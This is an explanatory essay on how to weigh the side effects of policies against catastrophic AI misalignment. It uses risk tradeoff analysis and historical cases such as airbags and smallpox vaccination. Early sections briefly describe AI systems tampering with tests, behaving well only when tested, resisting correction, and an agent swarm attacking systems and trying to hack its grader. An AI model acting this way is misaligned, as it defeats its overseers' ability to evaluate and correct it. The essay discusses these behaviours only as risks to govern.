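# Countervailing risks of measures against catastrophic AI misalignment

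## The measures proposed against misaligned AI

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control, from changes in training methods to treaties that states would back with force. Most of these measures could also do harm. An agency with the power to stop an AI company could misuse it, a country that slows its own laboratories may let a rival take the lead, and a delay in AI development would also delay any medicines AI would have helped to find. Regulators of drugs and pollution have long weighed the dangers of a remedy against the danger it removes. People working on AI policy have only begun to do this, and they disagree widely about how large the original danger is.

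### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it scores well on the tasks they set, rather than by writing its behaviour rule by rule. The system learns whatever raises its score, which is usually close to what the developers wanted. But a programming system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

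A misaligned AI system is a limited problem if engineers can switch it off and retrain it. The larger fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against them. Lawmakers have begun to address this risk in legislation. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way such an incident could happen. Many researchers worry about far greater harm, up to human extinction.

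A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the Illinois legislators used compute as a stand-in. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A model counts as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including any later modifications. This measure is rough, because a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less compute and fall outside the definition.

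Researchers who expect catastrophe argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work and pursue long tasks on their own. In their view, such a system will achieve any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so even slightly wrong goals give it a reason to resist correction. Testing may miss the problem, because a capable system can behave well whenever it detects a test. And a first failure with a system this capable might leave nobody able to try again.

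In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, adds two developments from the summer of 2026. First, he writes that AI systems have begun to build their own successors, and that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people can understand what it produces. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident alone cannot establish this forecast about capability.

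Others find the same record less alarming. The incident was discovered and did little harm, and developers can now study it and train against a repeat. Most systems in use do roughly what people ask of them. A system trying to take over would also have to defeat the other AI systems that people deploy in defence. Amodei (2026) takes a position somewhere between the two camps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of dice with fixed odds, and thinks that careful training, inspection of models and a willingness to hold them back can make the risk very small.

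Much of the disagreement is about whether stronger systems will fail in similar ways to weaker ones. If they will, developers can learn by trial and error, as engineers usually do. But if a system might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, its good record so far is weak evidence that it will keep behaving well.

### Seven families of measures

Alignment training changes the AI system itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues published a widely used method in 2017. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer. The developers then train the first system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Companies have since added written principles, such as the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Companies can do all this without a new law or anyone else's consent, which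 is a large part of its appeal. But this also leaves the company to decide what good behaviour is, and a system that has learned to obey will obey whoever controls it.

Under approval or licensing, a developer would need official permission before training a large model, or before releasing one, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate before its planes carry passengers. This gives power to the agency that grants permission and, to some extent, to the companies that can afford to meet its requirements. Senate negotiators were working on a version of this in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so the federal government would judge models instead of the states.

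Controls on chips and data centres rely on hardware being easier to monitor than software. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A government can block chip sales to a rival, keep a register of who owns chips, or require permission for very large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, February 2024) surveys the options and warns that badly designed versions would threaten privacy and centralise power. These controls most benefit the states that host the chip industry and, within those states, the officials who decide who may use computing power.

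Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or stopping the development of more capable AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Supporters of a longer halt want an international agreement not to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until someone can do so safely. They accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think a race would be worse. Such an agreement would give power to its inspectors and reward any state or company that managed to cheat.

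Amodei's September proposal belongs to this family but is milder. He calls it pacing, and says expressly that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his view a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the failures of strong ones. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

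1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and had begun working with such evaluators by November.
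2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can fall foul of competition law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon responded favourably, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction among the heads of the largest companies. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits of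 their own.

People already disagree about whom pacing would empower. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race when he asked for it to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. This objection is strongest against the second step, in which competitors would set limits together. It is weaker against the first step, which lets outsiders in, though much still depends on who picks the evaluators. In November Amodei moved some way towards public rules by outlining legislation that covers risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

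Under a single project, one national or international institution would do all the most advanced AI work, so no competitor could force it to hurry. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone could develop advanced AI while a moratorium stopped everyone else. Proposals for a national project have mostly had other motives. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to Congress in November 2024 because it wanted the United States to develop AGI first. In either form, the project's governors would control the technology, and there would be no rival laboratory to turn to if they governed badly.

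Restricted access and secrecy are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy and run them, and no one can recall the copies. A developer may therefore secure its weights, offer its strongest models only to chosen customers and leave some research unpublished. In an early example, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 language model for most of 2019. These measures benefit insiders such as company staff, selected customers and, if governments take part, security officials. Outside researchers become less able to check the insiders' claims.

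The last measure is enforcement by sabotage or force, which its proponents mostly present as a backstop for the other measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping AI development, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Only states with strong armed forces or intelligence services could make such threats, and each would have to judge a rival's intentions from partial evidence.

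### What binds anyone in December 2026

Little of this is law. Three American states have passed statutes on frontier AI, and only California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law, as the law firm Cooley explained in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

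Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers, and a year later they must also maintain a safety framework and undergo audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

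These are transparency laws, which mainly produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain means to check. One Illinois provision resembles a licence, but it requires no official judgment of whether a model is safe. From January, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee.

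Two other sets of rules are legally binding. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, more for national security than out of fear of misalignment. Amodei proposes keeping those controls while seeking talks with China on safety.

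Congress has passed no counterpart to the state laws, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it contains no legally binding rules. The companies were told to press ahead and police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The stronger measures, which could stop a model or a company, therefore remain almost entirely proposals, and most claims about their side effects have to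 rest on analogy and argument.

### Target risk and countervailing risk

Many people who have had a heart attack take a small dose of aspirin every day to lower their chance of having another. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, which also makes stomach bleeding more likely. A second heart attack is the target risk, the one the patient takes the drug to reduce. Bleeding is a countervailing risk, one that the remedy creates or increases. After a heart attack, doctors usually judge that the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding. For a healthy seventy-year-old the benefit is smaller, and American guidelines since 2022 have advised against starting daily aspirin.

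The target risk of the measures described above is catastrophe from misaligned AI. Cardiologists can estimate the risks they treat from trials with thousands of patients, but nobody has similar data for AI. A measure that looks prudent to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five may therefore look reckless to someone who puts it at one in ten thousand. In 1995, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a formal method for comparing a target risk with the risks created by reducing it, which they called risk tradeoff analysis.

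## How risk tradeoff analysis works

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which American campaigns against one danger to health or the environment had created others. They asked regulators to look for all the important effects of a measure, weigh them with the aim of reducing total risk, and then look for a better measure that avoids the tradeoff. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, sums up these steps as confront, compare and innovate.

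Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, took much of the theory from medicine. Doctors call an injury iatrogenic if the treatment caused it. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to such an injury and that 14% of the injuries were fatal. Few people would conclude from this that hospitals should close, and Wiener likewise thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. But he argues that regulators could have done much better if they had paid attention to side effects.

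### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify a countervailing risk by whether it is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of their book, explains the four resulting types.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Offset: surgery on the artery in the neck prevents strokes, but causes a stroke in some patients | Transfer: antibiotics cure one patient's infection, but breed resistant bacteria that infect others |
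| **Different kind of harm** | Substitution: aspirin prevents heart attacks, but makes stomach bleeding more likely | Transformation: removing asbestos protects a building's occupants from cancer, but the workers who remove it may have accidents |

In an offset, an analyst can subtract the strokes a treatment causes from the strokes it prevents. A substitution requires a judgement about how bad bleeding is compared with a heart attack, although the patient who makes that judgement bears both risks. A transfer requires no such comparison, but it is harder to justify to the people who newly face the danger. A transformation raises both difficulties because it exposes different people to a different kind of harm.

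The analyst should count only the change in risk that the measure causes. Workers who remove asbestos would otherwise do different jobs, many of them also dangerous. The countervailing risk is therefore the difference in accident rates between the two jobs, which may be much smaller than the accident rate in asbestos removal.

### Choosing among imperfect options

Wiener's rule is to choose the option that maximises ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the fall in the target risk and ΔCR is the rise in countervailing risk. Several popular maxims conflict with this rule.

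Suppose an industrial solvent gives 100 workers a year fatal cancer. Factories can switch to another solvent that is safe to breathe but catches fire easily. The more tightly a regulator restricts the old solvent, the more workers die in fires.

| Rule | Cancer deaths prevented each year | Fire deaths caused each year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Partial ban | 70 | 10 | 60 |
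| Near-total ban | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Total ban | 100 | 110 | −10 |

The partial ban is best. But a regulator who had promised to "do no harm" could require only the warning labels, which would result in 40 more deaths a year than the partial ban. A regulator who ignored side effects would impose the total ban, which is worse than doing nothing. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom recommended something close to this second regulator's approach. He thought agencies could not foresee every consequence, and could safely neglect some because every important interest would have a watchdog somewhere in government.

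A third maxim is that regulation should do more good than harm. This excludes the total ban but doesn't help in choosing among the other three rules, which all pass. A regulator who adopted the strictest rule that passed would impose the near-total ban and save 20 fewer lives a year than with the partial ban. Wiener insists that a countervailing risk matters even when it is smaller than the benefit, because it can still change which option is best, as it does here.

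Counting a countervailing risk can also change whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose the money that factories spend on the partial ban could have saved 62 lives elsewhere. The ban saves 8 more lives than that if the 10 fire deaths are ignored, but 2 fewer once they are counted.

The analysis so far assumes that the numbers are known. In practice someone has to find them, and workers keep dying of cancer in the meantime. Wiener therefore adds a second condition, which is to minimise the cost of deliberating plus the cost of the errors that remain. Suppose the regulator is ready to impose the partial ban but sees one chance in ten that the new solvent also causes a slow lung disease, which would kill another 100 workers a year under that ban. A one-year study would settle the question. If it found the disease, the regulator would fall back on warning labels.

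Waiting a year with no rule in place loses 50 lives on average. Once finished, the study saves an average of 6 lives a year, so it is worth the wait only if the rule would then stand for more than about eight years. But if the regulator requires warning labels while the study runs, waiting loses only 30 lives, and the study makes up for them in five years. A cheap interim measure can therefore make careful analysis much easier to justify. Where the law instead keeps a product off the market until an agency has finished its analysis, as with new drugs, a long study deprives people of whatever good the product would have done in the meantime.

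To know whether a side effect is worth studying, one must have some idea of its size, which already takes some study. Deciding how much to deliberate also takes deliberation, and so on without end. Wiener does not claim to solve this problem. He thinks the answer has to come from institutions, since mathematics gives none. An agency can begin with a rough analysis and go further only if the result suggests that more analysis might change the conclusion. Governments can also give the decision to whichever body can examine side effects with the fewest resources.

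### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener borrowed a diagram from economics to show what a regulator can achieve. The vertical axis measures protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis measures protection against the countervailing risk. A curve called the risk protection frontier joins the best combinations a society can reach with its present resources and methods. It slopes downwards because, on the frontier, more protection against one risk means less against the other.

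In the solvent example, the total ban lies at the upper left of the curve and the warning labels at the lower right. Moving between them reduces either fires or cancers but increases the other. A regulator can argue about which point on the curve is best, but no choice of point removes the tradeoff.

Escaping the tradeoff requires shifting the curve outward. If chemists invented a solvent that was neither toxic nor flammable, a rule requiring it might prevent 95 cancers a year and cause only 5 other deaths. This would be a risk-superior measure because it would prevent more cancers and cause fewer other deaths than the partial ban. Real examples include airbags that adjust to the passenger and the antiseptics Joseph Lister developed in the 1860s, when surgeons had to weigh gangrene against the infections that followed amputation. In one hospital that Lister studied, the death rate from such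 infections fell from 45% to 15%.

Wiener acknowledges that such inventions can still involve tradeoffs. Antiseptics also damaged the patient's tissue, and Lister spent two decades trying to reduce this damage. Later surgeons turned to instruments sterilised by heat. Inventions also take money and time, so a regulator who waits for one when a decent measure is available leaves people exposed to the risk for longer.

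### Why regulators overlook side effects

Governments can give the target risk too much priority because they divide the work among agencies. A capable person who felt all the consequences of a decision would have no obvious reason to do so. One agency regulates the air, another the workplace and a third the roads, and each has little reason to watch what its rules do elsewhere. An air pollution rule, for example, can send waste into rivers or landfills, which are another agency's responsibility. Legislators add to the division, because narrow committees give more of them a chance to claim credit.

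Hospitals have a similar problem. The New York study found that 72% of injuries caused by medical care did not result from a doctor's error. A more common cause was poor sharing of information, as when one specialist prescribed a drug without hearing about an allergy that another specialist knew of. Still, specialists understand their own subject better, and at lower cost, than a generalist who tries to follow everything.

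Side effects are also easier to ignore when they fall on people with little influence. The same study found more injuries among patients who were old or uninsured, and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods, after allowing for other differences. In Esty's example, a well-organised community campaigns against an incinerator, which may then be built in a place with less political power. Lindblom's watchdogs do not help people whom nobody represents. Public attention is uneven too. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused an outcry, while the steady harm from burning coal attracted much less concern.

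Graham and Wiener's main advice was to "treat the whole patient", with modest central oversight of the agencies. Esty found this too abstract to be of much use and preferred Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. His criticism has some merit, since officials who see only part of a problem will not see the rest just because they are told to think broadly. But Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, warn that a single comprehensive regulator could concentrate power and magnify the effects of its mistakes. They would begin by getting existing bodies to coordinate. Anyone who proposes a single institution for advanced AI faces the same choice between central control and coordination.

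A regulator who looks at both risks may still hold them to different standards. Agencies often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a target risk, such as by relying on tests with the most sensitive laboratory animal, and defend this as better safe than sorry. Suppose such tests lead the regulator in the solvent example to expect three times as many cancers as there really are, while the estimate of fire deaths is accurate. The near-total ban now appears to save 220 lives and the partial ban only 200. The regulator chooses the near-total ban, and 20 more workers die each year than under the partial one. If the overestimate is more than sixfold, the regulator chooses the total ban.

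One could instead make pessimistic assumptions about both risks. Wiener thinks this would be some improvement, but he would rather treat the uncertainty evenly on all sides. A probability-weighted average over all the possibilities already includes the chance that a risk is worse than it looks, so adding a pessimistic assumption counts that chance twice. Opponents of a measure can just as easily be biased the other way, demanding hard proof of the target risk while accepting any plausible story about side effects.

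### Side effects and opportunity costs

Wiener uses a medical comparison to separate the countervailing risks of a regulation from its opportunity costs, meaning the other good things that people could have done with the same money and time. Opportunity costs resemble triage, in which a hospital with too few beds decides whom to treat first and some patients go without care as a result. Countervailing risks are more like iatrogenic injury, which is harm caused by the treatment itself and would continue even in a hospital with unlimited beds and free medicine.

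His everyday example is the morning shower. It takes time and hot water, which are opportunity costs, and its side effects include soap in the eye and the danger of slipping. Baths and showers killed roughly 300 Americans a year when he wrote. Reducing the opportunity costs may increase the side effects, since someone who hurries to save water is more likely to slip.

The distinction mattered in the 1990s because some economists were estimating how many deaths regulation caused by making people poorer, on the grounds that poorer people die younger. They sometimes called this risk-risk analysis. Wiener objected that they were only restating the financial cost in units of health. An analyst who looked only at spending would miss harms that a measure would cause even if it were free. Reducing ozone in city air, for instance, would let through more ultraviolet light and cause some cancers.

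The boundary between countervailing risks and opportunity costs is less clear when a regulation takes away something useful. Wiener counts the loss of a product's own safety benefits as a countervailing risk, and mentions that banning asbestos might worsen car brakes and cause more road deaths. By the same reasoning, if a pause in AI development delays a medicine, the resulting deaths are a side effect of the pause, because they would occur even if the pause cost nothing to administer. The salaries of the inspectors who enforce the pause, however, are an opportunity cost.

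### Harms without a common unit

The solvent example was easy because both risks were deaths, but people don't regard all deaths as equally bad. Wiener cites research in which people said they would prefer a fatal injury to a fatal cancer by a factor of about two. If the regulator counts each cancer death as two fire deaths, the partial ban and the near-total ban are exactly equal. Wiener lists other ways risks differ, including their timing, how uncertain they are and how fairly they fall on different groups.

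Some harms, such as the loss of a species or of political freedom, have no accepted unit of measurement. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that environmental policy is about values, and that economic calculation cannot settle it. Many environmentalists also feared that policymakers would neglect harms that had not been quantified. Since the costs of regulation are usually easier to measure than its benefits, this would favour less regulation.

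Wiener replies that "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily." He is right that a regulator who makes any choice has in effect given some weight to each harm. Esty adds that an open analysis is easier to check than a decision made without one. Neither point shows what the weights should be, but an analyst can calculate the weight at which the decision changes. People who disagree about values can then at least see whether their disagreement affects the result. In the solvent example, the near-total ban becomes the better choice if a death from cancer is more than twice as bad as a death by fire.

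Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, call the method one-sided because it looks for the harmful side effects of regulation and leaves out the beneficial ones. A rule against coal smoke, for example, may protect lungs and also slow climate change. They propose that agencies look for these ancillary benefits as well. Wiener says that the 1995 book had already called for this, but the 1998 formula has no term for such benefits. Adding one is easy, but the bias may be harder to remove in practice, because a company fighting a regulation has a strong incentive to pay for research into its harmful side effects but not its helpful ones.

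### Catastrophes with no record to learn from

Regulators know roughly how many people die in fires because fires happen every day. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) is about catastrophes so rare that nobody has this kind of experience with them. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it. Communities often learn to prevent this once they see the fish or the timber running out, but they can't learn in time from a catastrophe that strikes once, without warning.

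Wiener gives several reasons why societies neglect such risks. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. They also feel little more for a billion victims than for a few, which he calls mass numbing. The threat of punishment deters less than usual because a large enough disaster may leave no court to impose it. Wiener also expects the public to worry less than experts about these risks, though it often worries more about ordinary ones.

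Wiener argues from this that the inability to learn from a disaster is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty, which supporters of precaution tend to cite. A regulator that is uncertain about an ordinary risk can often sensibly try a measure, watch what happens and correct it. Wiener has long favoured this adaptive approach, but it fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to make the corrections.

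Precautions against an unlikely disaster can create a risk of other disasters. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener pointed out that an attempt to deflect an asteroid might worsen the collision, or break the asteroid into pieces more likely to hit the Earth. If the problem is that people neglect unlikely disasters, he wrote, it would be "ironic and mistaken" to neglect those that a remedy might cause.

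The result of the analysis depends heavily on the value assigned to human extinction. Posner valued it at $600 trillion, counting 12 billion present and future people at $50,000 each. He deliberately chose a low figure to show that precautions were worthwhile even then. At the $7 million per life that the American government then used, the 6 billion people alive at the time would alone have come to $42 quadrillion, or 70 times as much. If the loss is treated as infinite, as some people would treat it, any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small, would justify any finite harm. If the measure also carried its own chance of extinction, the regulator would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

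Analysts can sometimes compare risks without putting a value on the loss. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one route from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and raises the chance by another route from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The total risk falls from about 4 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000, so humanity is safer with the measure, whatever its survival is worth. This works only when the two outcomes are about equally bad. It also requires probabilities, which can only be judgements when there is no record of similar events. The method then shows what follows from those judgements but gives little help in forming them.

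### The dispute over solar geoengineering

Researchers have recently applied the method to solar geoengineering, an untried remedy for a danger that some people consider existential. It would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, perhaps by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Wiener and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthony Harding and others that in 2080, in a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, cooling of 1°C would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year from heat and cold but cause about 26,000 through ozone damage and acid pollution.

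The estimate that makes this look like an easy decision by Wiener's rule leaves out the effects that worry critics most. Countries might fight over who controls the temperature. If they started spraying and then had to stop, the planet would warm very quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Governments might also do less to cut emissions because they expected to rely on geoengineering.

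Duncan McLaren, who has signed a proposal for an international agreement not to use geoengineering, argues that risk-risk analysis has so far been biased in favour of it. Analysts tend to compare a warming world with geoengineering to a warming world without it, as though faster emissions cuts were not an option. In his view, they also assume that good rules will contain the dangers of geoengineering, although governments have failed to agree on good rules for climate change itself. He adds that advocates invoke an existential threat to get geoengineering considered, and then assess it with methods made for road safety. Someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome might reject geoengineering because of termination shock alone, even if its average outcome were better.

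In Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023), McLaren accepts that there is no inherent reason to reject the method, provided that analysts deal with these problems and include geopolitical risks and a broad range of scenarios.

Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener (2026), in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, reply that the critics have mistaken a narrow version of the method for the whole. They say a proper analysis compares many policies, including deeper emissions cuts, and considers political risks that nobody can quantify. They add that studying a technology does not endorse it, and that refusing to study it will not stop a country from using it. Wiener and colleagues answer McLaren's demand for wider public participation by arguing that one must analyze the risks to know whom a policy would affect and therefore whom to invite.

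These answers defend the method well in principle, but they don't show that the analyses people actually carry out are balanced, which was a large part of McLaren's complaint. In 1998 Wiener offered a formula for the best policy, although he called it a first approximation. By contrast, Borsuk and colleagues say that risk-risk analysis is not a prescriptive decision rule and imposes no single metric, so one can combine it with cost-benefit analysis or precautionary reasoning. This broader version is easier to defend, but two people could follow it faithfully and choose opposite policies.

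McLaren's point about emissions cuts is the hardest to fit into the formula. The target risk from climate change depends on what governments do, and they may do less if they think a remedy is on the way, whereas building a rocket to deflect an asteroid does not make the asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. Wiener and colleagues include this effect among the risks and describe the evidence as mixed, with many studies finding no such effect or the opposite one. An AI company might similarly build more dangerous systems because it trusted its safeguards. In such cases an analyst has to predict how people will react to a measure before estimating how much it reduces even the target risk.

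## Past safety measures that created new risks

### Airbags in American cars

A lap and shoulder belt cut the risk of death for someone in the front seat by 45%, but in 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore required carmakers to protect people who didn't buckle up, and in 1991 Congress decided that all new cars should have airbags. An airbag has to inflate very fast to catch an unbelted adult before he reaches the dashboard. It can hit anyone already in the space it fills at up to 150 miles per hour, according to Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website.

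Most of the people killed by airbags were children. A baby in a rear-facing seat had its head close to the dashboard, and an unbelted child slid forward when the driver braked. Short drivers who sat near the steering wheel were also at risk. Wiener cites NHTSA's January 1997 count that passenger airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, while driver airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. The passenger airbag was a risk transfer, since it moved the same kind of harm from adults to children. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues estimated in the medical journal JAMA that passenger airbags raised the risk of dying in a frontal crash by about a third for children under ten in the front seat.

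These deaths stood out because they happened in minor crashes that people normally survive. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 history of the episode, describes how the agency's investigators confirmed the first airbag death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. They recorded the speed of each crash, who wore a belt and whether the driver had braked, and used this to work out who was in danger and why. Engineers could have known earlier, because technical papers had discussed the danger to children since the 1970s, when an unbelted child died this way in one of the roughly 10,000 cars that General Motors had sold with airbags.

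NHTSA warned parents in 1991 and again in 1995, and in 1996 it joined carmakers and insurers in a national campaign to move children to the back seat. In March 1997 it changed its crash test so that carmakers could fit less powerful bags. These bags killed far fewer children while keeping most or all of their benefit for adults. Wiener had expected them to save fewer adults and thought only "smart" bags would avoid the tradeoff. A rule issued in 2000 required advanced airbags, which can adjust to the size and position of the occupant, in all new light vehicles by September 2007.

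Moving children to the back seat probably helped at least as much as redesigning airbags in the early years, because many older cars with the original airbags were still on the road. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children up to age three who rode in front fell from 26% to 8% in three states that NHTSA studied, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, the share riding in front fell only from 39% to 35%, and deaths hardly fell.

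NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 people killed by airbags up to January 2009, 191 of them children. Yearly deaths peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008. Over the whole period, passenger airbags saved an estimated 5,117 lives, or about 28 for each child they killed. In the 1997 count, that ratio was about five. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, all frontal airbags together saved 70,059 lives through 2019.

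A later fault took much longer to correct. Airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata could deteriorate over years of heat and humidity, then burst and spray metal into the car. Mueller counts 23 confirmed deaths in the United States and an estimated 67 million recalled vehicles, of which 6 million still had the old airbags. The harm appeared only after years of use, when carmakers had already installed the part in tens of millions of cars.

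### Smallpox vaccination in Britain

Engineers made airbags safer by changing them. The smallpox vaccine stayed much the same, but vaccination became harder to justify because the disease was disappearing. Parliament made infant vaccination compulsory in England and Wales in 1853. By the 1930s smallpox no longer circulated in Britain, and the remaining danger was that a traveller would bring it in.

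The smallpox vaccine was a live virus that usually caused only a sore on the arm, but in a few people it spread across the skin or damaged the brain. *Developments in Vaccination and Control, 1900-1966*, a chapter by Frank Fenner and colleagues in the World Health Organization's history of smallpox, reports 51 cases of brain disease among 3.7 million vaccinated children under two in England and Wales between 1951 and 1970. In most countries' records, about 30% of patients who developed brain inflammation after vaccination died.

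Members of Parliament, notably Joyce Butler, asked ministers how these deaths compared with deaths from smallpox. The figures below come from the ministers' answers in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and from later answers (Hansard 1962, 1965).

| Period | Deaths from smallpox | Deaths linked to vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–58, all ages | 89 | 151 |
| 1939–58, children up to five | 3 | 103 |
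| Year to April 1962 | 24 | 17 |
| 1964 | 0 | 3 |

These numbers make the vaccine look worse than the disease, but they don't settle whether Britain should have stopped using it. Vaccination may have been the reason so few people died of smallpox. The disease could still kill, as it did in the year to April 1962, when travellers brought it into the country several times. Ministers also could not state the risk per person vaccinated, because they did not know how many people had received the vaccine.

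The virologist George Dick estimated that routine smallpox vaccination would kill about 150 people in the United Kingdom between 1970 and 2000. For smallpox to kill as many without it, travellers would have to bring in the severe form of the disease 50 times over the same period. They had done so 13 times in the previous 20 years, a rate of about 20 times in 30 years, and the World Health Organization's eradication campaign was making importations less likely. This comparison assumed that doctors would find and contain outbreaks. But continuing routine vaccination would not have fully protected the country either, since recorded vaccinations of children under two in 1964 equalled only 32% of a year's births.

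Gareth Millward's history, *The development of the vaccination programme*, describes the decision about when to stop smallpox vaccination as a political and scientific minefield. The vaccine was so old that nobody had tested it in the kind of trial officials expected by the 1950s. In July 1971 Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, accepted expert advice to end routine vaccination of children. According to Hansard (1971), vaccination would continue for health workers likely to meet a case and for travellers to countries that still had the disease.

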